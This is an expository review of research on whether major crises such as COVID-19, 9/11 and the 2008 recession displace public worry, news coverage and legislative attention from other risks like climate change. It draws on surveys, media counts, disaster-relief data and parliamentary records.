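*Moral Bandwidth and Environmental Concerns in the Time of COVID* (Berazneva, Graeber and colleagues, 2023) uses interviews from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that began in 1984. The survey was under way on 18 March 2020, when Chancellor Angela Merkel told Germans on television that no challenge since the Second World War had demanded so much common action. The study compares people interviewed in the 20 days before the speech with people interviewed in the 20 days after it, about 7,690 in all. Although the survey is a panel, the two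 groups are different people. Their interview dates probably had little to do with their opinions, however, and the groups had similar backgrounds.

Concern about the economy rose modestly but clearly after the speech, by 0.18 standard deviations. Concern about climate change also rose, by 0.07, though this increase faded over the following weeks. Berazneva and colleagues don't conclude that worry is unlimited, because climate change may rank so high among Germans' concerns that other worries would decline first. But concern about immigration, social cohesion and peace didn't fall either. The study can't detect slow displacement, since 20 days is a short time for people to tire of worrying.

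*Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024) found a strong rise in climate worry across 28 European countries between 2016 and 2021, including a slight rise between 2020 and 2021. People who feared COVID-19 more also worried more about the climate. The rise is good evidence against a large fall in climate worry during the pandemic. The link between the two fears is weaker evidence, because anxious people tend to give high answers to both questions.

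### Worry and attention in six cities

Sisco and colleagues studied both worry and attention in the USA, Italy and China. An earlier version of their study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), contains much of the detail. They collected about 15,000 survey responses between December 2019 and August 2020 in Beijing, Shanghai, Milan, Rome, Dallas and New York. People rated how worried they were about several threats and how much they had been thinking and talking about them. The researchers gathered 17.6 million tweets, 82,000 news articles and daily COVID-19 case counts for the same months and cities. They also surveyed 5,059 Americans in April 2020.

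They then estimated how each measure changed as COVID-19 cases rose or, for tweets and news, as COVID-19 took up more of the discussion. The table gives the results from the earlier version. A plus sign means the measure rose with COVID-19, and sizes are comparable only within a column.

| Threat | Worry | Thinking about it | Tweets | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
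| Terrorism | no clear change | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| The economy | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| Jobs and unemployment | +0.06 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.01 |

Attention to climate change and terrorism, which were unrelated to COVID-19, fell on all three measures, while worry about climate change rose slightly and worry about terrorism didn't change. Both worry and attention increased for the economy and jobs, which COVID-19 was making worse, presumably because people saw them as part of the same disaster. So attention wasn't simply a fixed total, since COVID-19 didn't reduce attention to every other subject.

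These effects are small. As COVID-19 cases rose, people thought less about climate change, but the drop was only about a sixth the size of the increase in thinking about the economy. Sisco and colleagues used the phrase "worry begets worry" to describe a rise in worry that included terrorism. But their estimated increase for terrorism was 0.001, with a standard error four times that size, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

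In the same regression, worry about climate change and worry about terrorism both fell by about 0.001 points a day, apart from any effect of case numbers. Over eight months that is about a quarter of a point, which could be more than the rise linked to cases. Worry about the economy showed no such decline. The long pandemic may have slowly reduced other worries, or people may have got bored with the survey. Either could also explain the small fall in Norway, which was likewise unrelated to people's fear of the virus. This downward trend is probably the best remaining argument for a finite pool of worry during COVID-19, though it has many possible explanations.

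Sisco and colleagues also looked at change within individuals. When a person's worry about COVID-19 rose between interviews, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too. This is stronger evidence than the European correlation because a person's temperament changes little between interviews and so can't explain the increase. It still doesn't prove that one worry caused the other, since a lost job or a bad week could have raised both.

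The connection may arise because people see COVID-19 and climate change as related. They might think, for example, that both come from human interference with nature, or that both show what happens when governments ignore scientists. If this were the whole explanation, the connection should disappear among people who see no similarity between the two. Sisco and colleagues found that perceived similarity explained only part of the connection. Affect generalization could explain the rest, but so could measurement error, because a few survey questions capture perceived similarity only roughly and may understate how much it explains.

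If worry spread only between risks that people already see as linked, a pandemic might raise fear of laboratory accidents but would not raise fear of nuclear war. The American sample suggests that worry spread quite selectively. With party, ideology, age and other characteristics held constant, a person one point more worried about COVID-19 was 0.49 points more worried about climate change, 0.17 more about the economy, 0.07 more about immigration and 0.01 more about illegal immigration. A general tendency to worry would have raised all four. American politics may explain part of the pattern, because by April 2020 Democrats were more worried than Republicans about both the virus and the climate, and controlling for party only partly removes that effect.

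People who worried more about COVID-19 also tended to support climate policies more. Each extra point of worry was associated with 0.24 points more support in China, 0.40 in Italy and 1.06 in the USA. However, these are again comparisons between more and less worried people.

Some evidence from tweets disagrees with the surveys. The University of Pennsylvania's *New Research Published by PPE Postdoctoral Fellow Pei-Hsun Hsieh* (2025) describes an analysis of nearly 24 million climate tweets, which found that the tweets changed in number and in other ways as the pandemic got worse.

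### The 2008 crisis and economic hardship

The idea of a finite pool of worry was popular well before the pandemic, largely because of earlier crises. According to Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, Weber attributed a dip in American concern about climate change in 2001 to 9/11, and another in 2008 to the financial collapse. The share of Americans who called climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009, according to figures O'Keeffe takes from Weber. But these figures come from separate polls three years apart, and in that time Americans had also elected a new president and begun arguing about a climate bill.

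Comparisons between places are more persuasive. Grist (2010) described a California study in which fewer residents chose the environment as the most important policy issue when their county's unemployment rate rose. Climate Policy's *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* (2020) summarised an analysis of more than 155,000 respondents in 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017, which found that rising unemployment could sharply reduce concern about climate change in the short term.

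Differences in survey questions may partly explain why a recession might reduce concern about the climate when a pandemic didn't. The Californian study counted people who chose the environment as their most important issue, and, as in Zhu's equation, that number can fall without anybody worrying less. This happened during COVID-19. Clean Energy Wire's *Climate change remains big public concern despite pandemic* reports a survey of 7,200 adults in seven European countries, carried out in December 2019 and June 2020. The share who called climate change the world's most pressing issue fell from 32% to 28%, while the share who named epidemics rose from 6% to 20%. Yet 69% were still "quite" or "a great deal" worried about climate change, about the same as before.

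Hardship may also make people less willing to believe that climate change is serious. Climate policies cost money, and a family that can no longer afford them has a reason to decide that the problem is exaggerated. This would fit the research on the 2008 recession that Evensen and colleagues cite, in which the loss of concern took the form of doubt about whether climate change was real or serious. An earthquake or an epidemic doesn't create that motive unless it also makes people poorer.

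COVID-19 caused a recession, and worry about the economy rose sharply in both the German study and the six-city study without reducing worry about the climate. This is good evidence against the idea that fear of hardship crowds out other fears. It is weaker evidence about whether hardship itself does so, because many governments replaced much of the income people lost.

*War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans’ willingness to support climate measures* (Rinscheid and Koos, 2023) reports an experiment that comes closer to separating the two kinds of crisis. In April 2022, 5,438 Germans were randomly assigned to imagine one of four situations for the coming autumn. The first group imagined that the war in Ukraine had cut off Russian raw materials and prices had soared. The second imagined that a new variant of the virus had brought back severe restrictions. The third imagined both, and the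 fourth imagined that the war was over and the pandemic mostly under control. Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, how willing they were to bear higher costs and give up personal freedoms for the climate.

The war scenario had no detectable effect on either answer. The pandemic scenario raised willingness to pay by 0.13 points and willingness to give up freedoms by 0.15. These gains are small, and respondents only had to imagine an expensive winter. But Rinscheid and Koos note that newer research on recessions, with better measures of opinion, also finds no loss of support for climate policy. The claim that the 2008 crisis lowered climate concern therefore looks weaker than it did ten years ago, though the European data on unemployment are hard to dismiss.

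However, an experiment by Bostrom and colleagues, as described by Gregersen and colleagues, found that American internet users tended to support policies for whichever threat they were focusing on, climate change or COVID-19. Bostrom and colleagues took this as evidence for a finite pool of worry, although a finite pool of attention would explain it equally well.

### Terrorist attacks

There is much less evidence on terrorist attacks than on COVID-19. Weber's account of the 2001 dip depends on when the dip occurred, and the 9/11 survey by Lerner, Fischhoff and their colleagues began after the attacks, so it has no earlier answers for comparison.

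Lundberg (2026) did have before-and-after data for *Event-Driven Changes in Homeland Security Risk Perception*. In 2016, Lundberg surveyed users of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, about ten hazards, including terrorism, natural disasters and cyber threats. Attacks such as the June shooting at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, which killed 49 people, raised concern significantly, while natural disasters had less effect.

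Lundberg analysed both absolute concern and relative concern, meaning concern about one hazard compared with the others. Only the absolute figures directly test the finite pool of worry hypothesis, because relative concern about a hazard can fall when concern about others rises, even if people worry about it as much as before. A large response to attacks doesn't by itself show what happened to concern about the other nine hazards.

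Baucum, John and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Risk Perception for Soft Target Terrorism*, give a reason to expect that an attack the size of the Orlando shooting would displace little worry about other risks. They surveyed a panel of 496 Americans every month from June to November 2016. The shooting happened during the first round, and people who answered after it judged another attack much more likely than people who answered before it (by 0.44 standard deviations). But they weren't more afraid, and they hadn't changed their behaviour. The average estimate of an attack's likelihood rose between June and July and was back at the June level by August. If an attack changes what people expect without making them more frightened, it hasn't used up any of the limited pool of worry, and there isn't much new fear to spread to other risks.

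Attacks on the scale of 9/11 may be different, and so may wars. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites evidence that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts, but describes the evidence for the finite pool of worry as mixed overall.

### Worries that are less established than climate change

Most of this evidence concerns climate change, and worry about it may be unusually hard to shift. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry in the UK, since opinions tend to harden as people become familiar with a subject. Europeans and Americans heard about climate change constantly in the ten years before the pandemic. Few had thought as much about engineered viruses or AI, so a new disaster could probably change their answers on those subjects more, in either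 direction. After the Fukushima accident, for example, Japanese researchers found less anxiety about some seemingly unrelated hazards, such as chemical food additives.

None of the panels described above asked about nuclear war or AI. The closest question was the German survey's item on "maintaining peace". Concern about it was almost exactly the same before and after Merkel's speech, with a margin of error of about a tenth of a standard deviation each way. That rules out a large fall within a few weeks, but the item covers far more than nuclear weapons. Apart from climate change, the only other result for a catastrophic risk is that worry about terrorism held steady in the six cities.

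Repeated surveys cover more risks but question new people each time. The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, commissioned its World Risk Poll in 2019 and again in 2021, before and after the pandemic began, and included questions on AI and climate change. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, has polled people in several countries about dangers that include nuclear war. Because neither survey tracks the same people, a change in its averages would be ambiguous in the same way as the American fall from 47% to 35%, and an unchanged average could hide some people becoming more worried and others less.

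Crowding out is also hard to detect when people start with little worry about a risk. If most people rate their worry about AI at 1 or 2 out of 5, the average can't fall far even if they become much more afraid of something else, so crowding out will look like containment. Researchers could reduce this problem by also asking how often people think about a danger, or what they would give up to reduce it. The Norwegian panel interviews its members two or three times a year, so adding a few such questions about nuclear war and AI would provide a baseline for measuring the effects of the next disaster.

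## News and social media coverage during a crisis

If disasters crowd out attention to other risks, the effect should be easiest to see in news coverage, because a bulletin's length is fixed however much happens that day. When a jury acquitted the former American football star O.J. Simpson of murder on 3 October 1995, for example, the ABC, CBS and NBC evening bulletins each gave their first three segments to the verdict, 16 and a half minutes on average. NBC covered nothing else that night, CBS covered one other story and ABC covered four.

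The half-hour limit on network newscasts does not always hold. The networks abandoned it on 11 September 2001, and *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) had to leave that day out of its data.

### Swiss articles and tweets

Researchers usually measure displacement by counting the stories in news archives that match certain keywords each day, then comparing that count with an estimate of what it would have been without the disaster. Climate stories cluster around summits, protests and fires, so the estimate depends a lot on which months it is based on.

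*How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change* (2021) applies this method to Switzerland. The researchers collected about 1.06 million articles, the full output of 34 Swiss news outlets between April 2019 and October 2020, and tracked almost 300,000 Swiss Twitter users over the same months. From the data up to the end of January 2020, they projected how many climate articles and tweets there would have been without the pandemic, allowing for weekly patterns in the news. The actual number of climate articles was 46% below the projection, or about 60 fewer a day, and the number of climate tweets was 55% below.

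The researchers call COVID-19 a "killer issue", one that attracts so much coverage that other unsolved issues lose theirs, and climate change its "victim". Brosius and Kepplinger used both terms in a 1995 study of German television. At times up to 70% of Swiss coverage concerned the virus, and Brexit lost attention too. Twitter doesn't have a newspaper's space limits, so the fall in attention there suggests that people's time and interest were limited as well as editors' space.

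It is clearer that the pandemic reduced climate coverage than by how much. Ten months of data can't show how coverage varies over a normal year, and these months were unusually busy, with climate strikes, a Swiss national election and the Australian bushfires, so coverage would probably have dropped somewhat anyway. The pandemic also stopped many of the demonstrations and summits that reporters write about. An earthquake would take up space in the news without stopping demonstrations in other countries, so it might displace less climate coverage.

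Some climate activists tried to link their cause to the pandemic with hashtags such as #fighteverycrisis, but they had little success beyond other climate activists. In 2020, 11% of climate tweets mentioned COVID-19, while only 0.5% of COVID-19 tweets mentioned climate change.

### How long the gap lasted

The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder counts stories that mention "climate change" or "global warming" in newspapers and on radio and television around the world. In April 2020 global coverage was 59% lower than in January, according to MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2020). That comparison exaggerates the fall because January coverage was nearly double its level a year earlier, partly due to the Australian fires. Coverage in April 2020 was 40% lower than in April 2019. Coverage for 2020 as a whole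 was 23% lower than in 2019, but still the second-highest for any year since MeCCO's records began in 2004.

The American figures fit the idea that fixed length matters. Here is how climate coverage in April 2020 compared with April 2019:

| Outlet | Change from April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Five large US newspapers | +16% |
| US television | −69% |
| National Public Radio | −72.5% |

Newspapers can publish extra articles online, but a television bulletin has limited time. MeCCO attributes the rise in newspaper coverage of climate change mainly to stories linking the virus, President Trump and the climate, and to the 50th anniversary of Earth Day. Television had the same events to report but cut its coverage. Nightly news and Sunday shows on the main broadcast networks gave climate change 112 minutes in all of 2020, half as much as in 2019, according to a count by the press monitoring group Media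 Matters, cited by Nexus Media News.

The drop in climate coverage during the pandemic lasted roughly a year. MeCCO found that coverage was still 33% lower in December 2020 than in the previous December, and 28% lower in January 2021 than in the previous January. But coverage in 2021 as a whole was 55% higher than in 2020 and 19% higher than in 2019, the highest total on record, according to MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2021). Much of the recovery came late in the year. CU Boulder's *Climate change news coverage reached all time high* (2021) reports that newspaper coverage in October was more than double that of October 2020, around the United Nations climate summit in Glasgow. The organisers had postponed that summit from November 2020 because of the pandemic, so some of the missing coverage had moved to the following year.

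*COVID-19 media coverage decreasing despite deepening crisis* (Pearman, Boykoff and colleagues, 2021) reports that coverage of the pandemic declined after the first months of 2020 while the virus kept spreading. News outlets can therefore have room for other topics before a disaster ends. Coverage of those topics may return slowly, though, if the reporters who covered them have been reassigned. In Report Earth's *The worrying question about climate journalism right now*, a climate journalist recalls switching to cover the emergency, as many colleagues did.

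Climate coverage also falls in years without a pandemic. It dropped 14% in 2025 (CU Boulder Today, *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025*, 2026), and was 35% lower in the first five months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025 (MeCCO, *We live in troubled times*, 2026). Max Boykoff, who leads MeCCO, attributes the 2025 drop to newsroom cuts, readers' fatigue and the flood of news from the Trump administration, among other things. A 23% fall over a year is therefore not remarkable on its own. The speed of the 2020 fall is better evidence that COVID-19 caused it, since newspapers in ten of the countries MeCCO follows cut their climate coverage by a fifth or more between March and April.

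### Wars, recessions and related dangers

In *The crowding-out effect*, Djerf-Pierre (2012) studied 30 years of Swedish television news and found that economic and war news crowd out environmental issues in times of crisis. *How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change* takes this finding as a starting point.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Britain may have seen a shift similar to Sweden's. In *Cycle of silence*, published in The Conversation, the researcher Richard Thomas compares the BBC and ITV ten o'clock bulletins from 2007 and 2014 and finds much more coverage of the economy in 2014 and almost none of the environment. Comparing two separate years can't establish that one change caused the other.

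Environmental issues don't seem to crowd each other out of the news. On Sweden's main public news programme between 1961 and 2010, heavy coverage of one kind of environmental issue went with heavier coverage of other kinds. Eisensee and Strömberg looked for "disaster fatigue" on American networks, but found that the networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a natural disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. A disaster may therefore increase coverage of closely related risks while pushing less related ones out of the news.

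### Fewer climate tweets, in a calmer tone

Attention to climate change also fell on social media, but researchers disagree about whether the tweets also show a fall in worry. The political scientists Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh analysed nearly 19 million tweets in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (2022). Tweets mentioning "climate change" fell from about 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). The further fall in 2021 is surprising because Twitter had more users that year and newspapers were writing about the climate more than ever.

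Smirnov and Hsieh also compared days and weeks, controlling for media coverage, natural disasters and political events, and found that climate tweets fell when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. Every thousand new deaths was associated with 3,308 fewer climate tweets, according to Dunaief's *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns, SBU study says*. At that rate, a day with 3,000 deaths would have about 9,900 fewer climate tweets, compared with a daily average of about 22,000 in 2019.

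Facebook users in the United States did much the same. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) covers all the links that Americans shared there from August 2019 to December 2020. Before 24 March 2020, climate links made up 0.25% of all links shared on a typical day. From then until early August they made up 0.05%, a fall of 80%. The number of climate links also fell, so their smaller share wasn't just due to people sharing more links overall. Climate sharing recovered briefly that autumn during record wildfires and droughts, especially in the western states, then fell again.

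All of this is compatible with the surveys, since Sisco and colleagues also found that attention to climate change fell. The disagreement is about the emotional tone of the tweets. Smirnov and Hsieh found less fear and anger in climate tweets when COVID-19 was worse. They extended the analysis in *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022, which they scored with three lexicons (lists of words linked to particular emotions). Fear, anxiety and other negative emotions again declined during COVID-19 surges, most strongly in 2020 and less in each of the next two years. They treat the tone of the tweets as a measure of worry, so they interpret the decline as support for the finite pool of worry.

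But the tone can change because different people are posting. Suppose 100 people tweet about the climate in 2019, 50 of them frightened and 50 neutral, such as staff at solar companies. In 2020, 25 of the frightened people post about the virus instead. The frightened share of climate tweets falls from 50% to 33% because of a finite pool of attention, although nobody has become less frightened of climate change.

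A crisis can also change which aspects of climate change people discuss. Many of the early stories linking the virus to the climate were about falling emissions and cleaner air during lockdowns, as MeCCO noted at the time. A tweet about clear skies over northern Italy would probably score as less fearful than one about a burning forest, even if the same worried person wrote both. Dunaief asked Smirnov whether concern had dropped partly because emissions had, and Smirnov compared the drop in emissions to a crash diet, which does nothing for long-term health. That is a good reason not to have relaxed, but people may have relaxed anyway.

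Spisak and colleagues point out that some people may tell an interviewer they are worried about the climate because it sounds good, and might keep saying so after they have stopped caring. Still, surveys like that of Evensen and colleagues, which found almost no change, ask people directly. That makes them better evidence about worry than tweets, which are good evidence about attention. A study that followed the same Twitter accounts through the pandemic could do more to settle the argument, since it would remove the effect of some people falling silent.

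### The Olympics and disaster relief

Losing news coverage may not matter much if governments act on the problem anyway. Eisensee and Strömberg studied whether coverage affects the US government's response to natural disasters abroad. The worst disasters tend to get both more coverage and more aid, so simply comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't can't settle the question. Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that keeps a disaster off the air but is unrelated to how badly its victims need help.

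Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. For each one, they recorded whether the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC or CNN mentioned it and whether the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief. To measure competing news, they used the Olympic Games and "news pressure", the number of minutes that a typical bulletin gives to its top three segments, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster.

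Two storms in India illustrate how other news can crowd out coverage of a disaster. One killed 250 people in 1998, when there was little other news. US television networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which brought relief. The other killed 278 people in May 1999, on the day a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims received no US government relief.

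Across all the disasters, an extra minute of news pressure lowered the chance of coverage by 1.63 percentage points and the chance of relief by 1.19 points. Disasters during the Olympics were about 5 points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. These effects are sizeable because only about one disaster in ten made the news and one in five received relief. A disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

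If lost coverage is the only reason for the lost relief, dividing the second effect by the first gives the effect of being on the news:

1.19 ÷ 1.63 = 0.73

So coverage raised the chance of relief by about 73 percentage points. Eisensee and Strömberg's main estimate, which also uses the Olympics, is 68 points, with a standard error of 25. That estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news on a quiet day but not on a busy one. They put the average effect across all disasters at no more than about 16 points, because some catastrophes would get aid without television coverage and some small floods would not get it even with coverage.

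The same calculation using only the Olympics gives about 1.1, a rise of 110 percentage points, which is impossible for a probability. Imprecise estimates may fully explain this, but the Games might also reduce relief in another way, such as by distracting officials. Eisensee and Strömberg checked for this by leaving out the four most political summer Games, including Munich in 1972, and the result held. They also dropped the third of cases each year with the highest news pressure, reasoning that only very big stories distract officials. The estimated effects were similar or larger, though less precise.

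Flood victims lost aid because of the Olympics, which is the best evidence that lost coverage has consequences beyond the news. A finite pool of worry can't explain this loss, because few people are frightened of the Games.

In those years, a declaration allowed the ambassador to spend up to $25,000 at first, but more money could follow. In 2002, other US agencies spent an average of four dollars for every dollar that the disaster office spent. Eisensee and Strömberg measured whether relief came rather than how much, so their results don't show how much money was lost in total.

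Eisensee and Strömberg's result probably applies best to quick decisions that one official can make. An ambassador can act within days, while coverage is most lopsided. A budget for pandemic preparedness takes many months to pass, and by then other subjects may be back in the news, as climate change was in 2021. Eisensee and Strömberg expect coverage to influence domestic policy in similar ways, though perhaps less strongly, because people know more about domestic problems from their own lives.

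### Which disasters win coverage

A disaster has to win coverage before it can take any from other risks, and many disasters don't. Fetzer and Garg (2025), in *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, matched 3,769 disasters with 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources in 123 countries. They estimated how much more the media in other countries wrote about a country in the three days after a disaster there:

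| Disaster | Increase in foreign coverage of the country |
|---|---|
| Earthquake | 7.4% |
| Technological accident, such as a transport crash | 2.9% |
| Wildfire | 2.1% |
| Storm | 1.3% |
| Flood, drought or extreme temperatures | No clear increase |

Coverage also rises substantially when a disaster kills more than about 20 people, and each death adds more coverage when the country reporting the disaster has close social ties to the country struck. Fetzer and Garg's model predicts that a storm killing 100 people in Bangladesh would get about as much extra coverage in Germany as one killing 43 in Italy. The model explains only 19% of the variation in coverage, so its prediction for any single storm could be far off.

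American television networks favored similar kinds of disasters in earlier decades. They covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but fewer than 5% of epidemics, droughts and food shortages. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a food shortage had to kill almost 39,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. COVID-19 got much more coverage than earlier epidemics partly because it reached the reporters' own countries. A drought that foreign reporters barely notice can't push other risks out of their news, however many people it kills, so the disasters that displace the most coverage aren't necessarily the deadliest.

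## What legislatures did after 9/11 and COVID-19

Legislatures change subjects more slowly than news editors, who can drop one overnight. Committees plan hearings weeks ahead, and a bill can take years. Legislatures also keep much better records than newsrooms. Political scientists have sorted decades of these records by subject, so researchers can check whether a disaster takes legislators' time away from other risks.

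### How researchers count hearings and laws

Most of this work relies on the Policy Agendas Project, which grew out of research by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. In its US data, *Congressional Hearings* (Sullivan 2025) covers every hearing since 1946, and *Public Laws Codebook* (Theriault, Epp and colleagues 2023) covers every law since 1948. Researchers in other countries use a shared version of the project's topic scheme, the Comparative Agendas Project's *CAP Codebook*, which has 21 major topics, such as health, energy and defence, and 220 subtopics.

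Under the Policy Agendas Project's *Hearings Codebook*, coders give each hearing only one topic. This makes it easy to see whether health gained or lost hearings in a given year, but hard to track hearings on terrorism. Under the project's *General Coding Guidelines and Major Topics and Subtopics*, a hearing about terrorist attacks on crops counts as crop protection, and one about attacks on nuclear plants counts as nuclear energy. Only broad matters, such as the Department of Homeland Security's budget, go under a homeland security code.

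Suppose an agriculture subcommittee holds 20 hearings on crop protection in 2000, all about pests and disease. In 2002 it holds 20 again, but eight are about terrorists poisoning crops. Pests and disease have lost eight hearings, but the total is unchanged, which looks like containment. Detecting this kind of displacement requires reading the hearing summaries as well as the codes.

A member of Congress only has to persuade a committee chair to get a hearing, which the committee must usually announce a week in advance. But a law needs majorities in both chambers and normally the president's signature. A disaster should therefore show up in hearings sooner, and across more subjects, than in laws.

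### From the front page to the committee room

In *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) compared 15,435 congressional hearings held between 1996 and 2006 with 31,034 front-page stories in *The New York Times*, month by month, on 16 domestic topics. When a topic's share of the front page over the previous three months was one percentage point higher, its share of hearings was about 0.44 points higher.

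The effect of coverage on hearings was stronger during media storms. A storm occurs when coverage of a topic rises by at least 150% in a week, fills at least a fifth of the front page, and stays high for at least a week. The 61 domestic storms studied include 9/11, Hurricane Katrina and the school shooting at Columbine. Without a storm, each extra percentage point of coverage was associated with a 0.26-point increase in the topic's share of hearings. The increase was 0.39 points when there had been one month of storm in the previous three.

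The model also gives topics with a media storm a lower starting point. At the same level of coverage, a topic with one month of storm therefore has a larger predicted share of hearings than a topic without one only if it fills more than about 18% of the front page over three months. A short burst of headlines about a dam failure would probably not reach that level, but the coverage of 9/11 clearly did.

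Walgrave and colleagues also looked at the percentage of Americans who named each topic as the country's most important problem. After controlling for news coverage, they found that this percentage had no detectable effect on the next month's hearings. So a change in public opinion of the kind Zhu modelled may have little effect on Congress unless news coverage changes too.

Their study measures each topic's share of hearings rather than the number, so it can't show whether other topics had fewer hearings when one topic's share rose. It also leaves out defence, foreign affairs and trade, and therefore the hearings on the wars that followed 9/11. They don't claim that the newspaper's coverage caused the hearings, since a hurricane would produce both stories and hearings even if legislators never read the paper.

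### Terrorism on other committees' agendas

May and colleagues examined about 25 years of American policy on risks to the public, from before 9/11 to after it. They found that the threat of terrorism gained attention in several policy subsystems, but Congress increased its law-making in only some of them. Federal agencies' involvement also changed less than one would expect from a reorganisation as big as the creation of the Department of Homeland Security.

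For law, this is mostly evidence of containment. The evidence on attention is harder to interpret, because the study measures how far discussion of terrorism spread, not how much attention other risks received. When a food-safety committee starts to discuss terrorists poisoning milk, attention to terrorism has grown. Attention to salmonella may have fallen to make room, or the committee may have met more often. The new hearings may also have led to better tracking of all contaminated food, which would be spillover.

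May, Sapotichne and Workman (2009), in *Widespread Policy Disruption and Interest Mobilization*, also studied whether different organisations took part in eight subsystems after 9/11 disrupted them. Earlier theory suggested that uncertainty about policy, and about which committee was in charge, would bring in new interest groups and push old ones aside. The researchers found little of this, and few groups spreading from one subsystem to another. They attribute this to policymakers wanting to reduce the uncertainty, and so calling on the groups best equipped to help them write and carry out the policy.

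Relying on familiar experts is a sensible way to write rules quickly. An official who has two months to produce security standards for chemical plants will call the chemical engineers the office already knows. But this also limits spillover, because lessons often spread through the people who learned them. If earthquake experts are never included in discussions of terrorism, neither group is likely to learn what the other knows about, for example, getting people out of a collapsed building.

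Attention may be even scarcer inside the agencies than in Congress. *Organizing Attention* (May, Workman and Jones, 2008) traced how federal agencies dealt with terrorism from the 1980s until after 9/11. The new Department of Homeland Security concentrated attention to terrorism at the top. This was meant to allow quick decisions and firm control, but leaders can follow only a few things at once, so their control is quite limited. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles floods, earthquakes and hurricanes, became part of the department in 2003. If its officials had to wait for decisions from leaders occupied with terrorism, the emergency managers' complaint after 9/11 would make sense even if no legislator had turned against earthquake programmes.

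### Which subjects narrow a government's agenda

Some subjects seem to take up more of governments' agendas than others. In *Effects of the Core Functions of Government*, Jennings, Bevan and colleagues (2011) coded about 50,000 statements from the annual speeches in which governments in six countries set out their plans, such as the American State of the Union address and the British King's or Queen's Speech. The series began as early as 1945 and ended no later than 2008.

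To measure how widely each speech spread its attention over 19 topics, they used a formula called entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln(p)

Here p is the share of the speech on one topic, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means the sum over all topics. A speech about a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly across all 19 scores 2.94, the maximum. The averages ranged from 1.8 in France to 2.4 in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

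Jennings and colleagues found that speeches became narrower when governments gave more space to the economy, defence, foreign affairs or the running of government. Speeches that devoted half their space to foreign affairs, for example, scored about 0.5 lower on breadth. Speeches that gave more space to health or the environment tended to be broader. They conclude that a government attends to its core functions first, and takes up other subjects when those functions need less attention.

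If that is right, an attack that a government treats as a war should crowd out other issues more than an epidemic that it treats as a health problem. However, the defence result depends on the American speeches. Without them, the effect changes sign and is statistically insignificant. Jennings and colleagues cite 9/11 as an example of security displacing the environment and civil liberties, but they don't test it separately.

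The result for health is also partly arithmetic. In speeches as varied as these, giving a topic more space makes the speech more even until the topic takes up about a tenth of it, and less even after that. Health probably seldom took up a tenth of a speech in an ordinary year, so it would tend to look as if it didn't crowd out other topics. Jennings and colleagues say that the size of the core topics doesn't fully explain their effect, which may be true, but none of these speeches came from a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, when a head of government might spend half a speech on the virus and have to leave out other topics.

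They also estimate that only about 30% of a year's departure from the agenda's normal breadth carries over to the next year, and so about 9% to the year after. A narrowed agenda therefore broadens again fairly fast, but the government doesn't necessarily make up later for what it neglected.

### The German parliament during COVID-19

In the spring of 2020, parliaments in several countries, including France, Germany and Estonia, restricted their agendas to urgent or COVID-related matters, according to openDemocracy, which cited the Inter-Parliamentary Union. The French Senate cut its plenary meetings to one a week, with at most ten questions.

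In *What has happened and what has not happened*, Knill and Steinebach (2022) measured how the mix of legislation proposed in Germany changed during the COVID-19 pandemic. They coded the proposals submitted to the Bundestag, the lower house, into 20 policy areas and compared each area's share from January 2020 to February 2021 with its average share from 2016 to 2019.

| Policy area | Change in share of proposals |
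|---|---|
| Domestic commerce | +252% |
| Agriculture | +41% |
| Education | +38% |
| Environment | −24% |
| Technology | −26% |
| Civil rights | −27% |
| International affairs | −29% |
| Immigration | −70% |

Health didn't gain attention in parliament, even during the pandemic. Knill and Steinebach explain that once parliament had declared a health emergency, the government issued most health measures as executive orders, which never went through parliament. Parliament dealt mainly with the economic damage, through measures such as changes to insolvency law and a temporary cut in value added tax. This fits what Jennings and colleagues would predict, since the pandemic took up legislative time largely as an economic crisis.

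Of the 375 proposals from those 14 months, 85 referred to the pandemic. An area's gain was about seven percentage points larger for each such proposal. Knill and Steinebach argue that advocates compete to present their subject as relevant to a crisis, and that this is much easier for some subjects than for others. Unemployment, for example, was much easier to link to the virus than equal rights for same-sex couples were.

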